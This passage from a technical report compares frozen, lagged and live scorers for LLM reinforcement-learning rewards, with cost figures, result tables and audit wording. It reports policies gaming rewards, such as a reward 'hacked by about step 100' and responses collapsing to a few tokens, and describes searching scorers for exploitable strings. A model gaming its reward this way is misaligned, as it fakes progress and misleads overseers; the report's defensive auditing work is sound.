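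*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) shows how much an outside check can matter. It uses a 4-billion-parameter teacher to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The method strengthens a training signal according to what the student has already learned, but only where the teacher's signal points in the same direction. Freezing the student's side at its starting weights reduced average accuracy from 52.65% to 34.47%, while plain distillation reached 42.87%. With the student's signal live but the teacher's check removed, every response shrank to between 5 and 13 tokens and none was correct.

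| Experiment | What the compared model does | Frozen | Lagged | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Scores the reference answer | 24.72 | – | 21.26 |
| *NOVER* | Scores the reference answer | Broke down | Much more stable | – |
| *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* | Scores the policy's confidence | Hacked by about step 100 | – | Stable |
| *STEPS* | Marks important passages | 79.67 | – | 80.65 |
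| *Vision-OPD* | Teaches token by token | 79.40 | 79.68 | Near zero |
| *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* | Teaches token by token | Stable, weaker | Best | Diverged |
| *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* | Teaches token by token | Better | Worse | – |
| *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* | Adjusts a teacher's signal | 34.47 | – | 52.65 |

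Live models had the widest range of outcomes, from the best result in an experiment to complete failure. Lagged models did better than frozen ones in three of the four experiments that compared them, though by only 0.28 points in one. These results make a lagged scorer a reasonable candidate for long runs, but the evidence is too indirect to make it the default.

### What scoring costs

All three kinds of scorer must run once over the reference answer, so the compute they need depends mainly on how much text comes before the answer and how many times a method scores each response. Miao and colleagues measured 3.14 seconds per training step, or 3.4% of step time, for their frozen 3B scorer, which also occupied 6.8 GB of memory on each GPU. The whole run grew from 3.71 to 4.84 hours, but scoring accounted for only about nine minutes of the increase. Most of it came from longer responses, because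 the reward led the policy to search more.

In *NOVER*, scoring takes about 5% of training time. The policy and scorer share one base model and differ only in a LoRA adapter, which has about 0.4% as many parameters as the full model, so a lagged copy needs hardly any extra memory. A frozen snapshot would also need very little, since the software can switch back to the starting adapter.

A live scorer needs no second set of weights, but scoring can still take up much of a training step. Chen and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question, with up to six searches in each, and scored the reference answer after every search. This took 164 seconds of a 525-second step, or 31%. The step was only about 15 seconds longer than without likelihood scoring, partly because generation became 86 seconds faster. The policy had learned to stop searching once it had enough evidence, and the longest responses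 fell from about 6,000 tokens to 4,000. Another policy might not become more concise, so time estimates should include the full scoring time.

For a tester, repeating the prefix search on a moving scorer may cost more than any of these.

### Which scorer to choose

A frozen scorer is a sensible first choice when the reward also includes a correctness check. It makes the test before training more useful, and a pilot run can show whether the policy finds something that the search missed. The scorer may still become a poor guide to the policy as training continues. The tester can check for this by comparing the frozen scores with the current policy's own scores on the same samples. *EDIT* made a similar comparison for its grading model and found that the divergence stayed about the same throughout the reasoning. If the two scorers begin to rank samples differently, the tester should use correctness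 on held-out questions to decide which one is wrong.

When a long run outgrows its frozen scorer, replacing the scorer at fixed intervals is easier to audit than updating it at every step, which leaves too little time to test each new version. The scorer's weights stay constant between replacements, during what *When Should the Teacher Move?* calls an isolation period. A tester can use this period to search the next copy for exploitable strings before it scores any training samples. If the search finds one, the researchers can keep the old scorer while they change the template or reward. A 5,000-step run with a replacement every 500 steps would need ten searches, including the one before training. The partial updates in *NOVER* allow the same procedure because its scorer is fixed for 100 steps at a time.

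A live scorer makes most sense for short answers with one acceptable wording, where the raw-probability reward equals the policy's chance of giving the reference answer. It is harder to justify for proofs and prose, where log-probability rewards have made reasoning disappear. Someone who chooses it should plan to run searches at several checkpoints and re-score saved text to measure drift.

An audit report should state which weights the tester searched, which strings and questions the search covered, and which control the tester compared against. "This reward cannot be hacked" is too strong a claim for any of the three scorers, because no search covers every text a policy could write. In the model sentences below, $e$ is the highest lift found on held-out questions, including a margin for sampling error, and $T$ is the last training step covered. The report should give both as numbers.

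| Scorer | What a test on the starting weights covers | Further checks | Measured scoring cost | What an audit may claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The scorer used throughout the run, for the strings, questions, template and formula tested | Pilot run with correctness logged; comparison with the policy's own scores as training continues | 3.4% of step time for Miao and colleagues | "No tested string had a lift above $e$, and the weights we tested score the entire run." |
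| Lagged | The scorer used until its first update | A search on each new copy before it is used; correctness before and after each update | About 5% of training time for *NOVER* | "No tested string had a lift above $e$ on any scorer copy used up to step $T$. We have not tested later copies." |
| Live | The scorer used at the first step; later steps only if measured drift is small | Searches at several checkpoints; re-scoring of saved text; a control without reasoning; correctness on held-out questions | 31% of step time for Chen and colleagues, mostly offset by faster generation and other savings | "No tested string had a lift above $e$ at the checkpoints listed, the last at step $T$. We have not tested the weights between them." |
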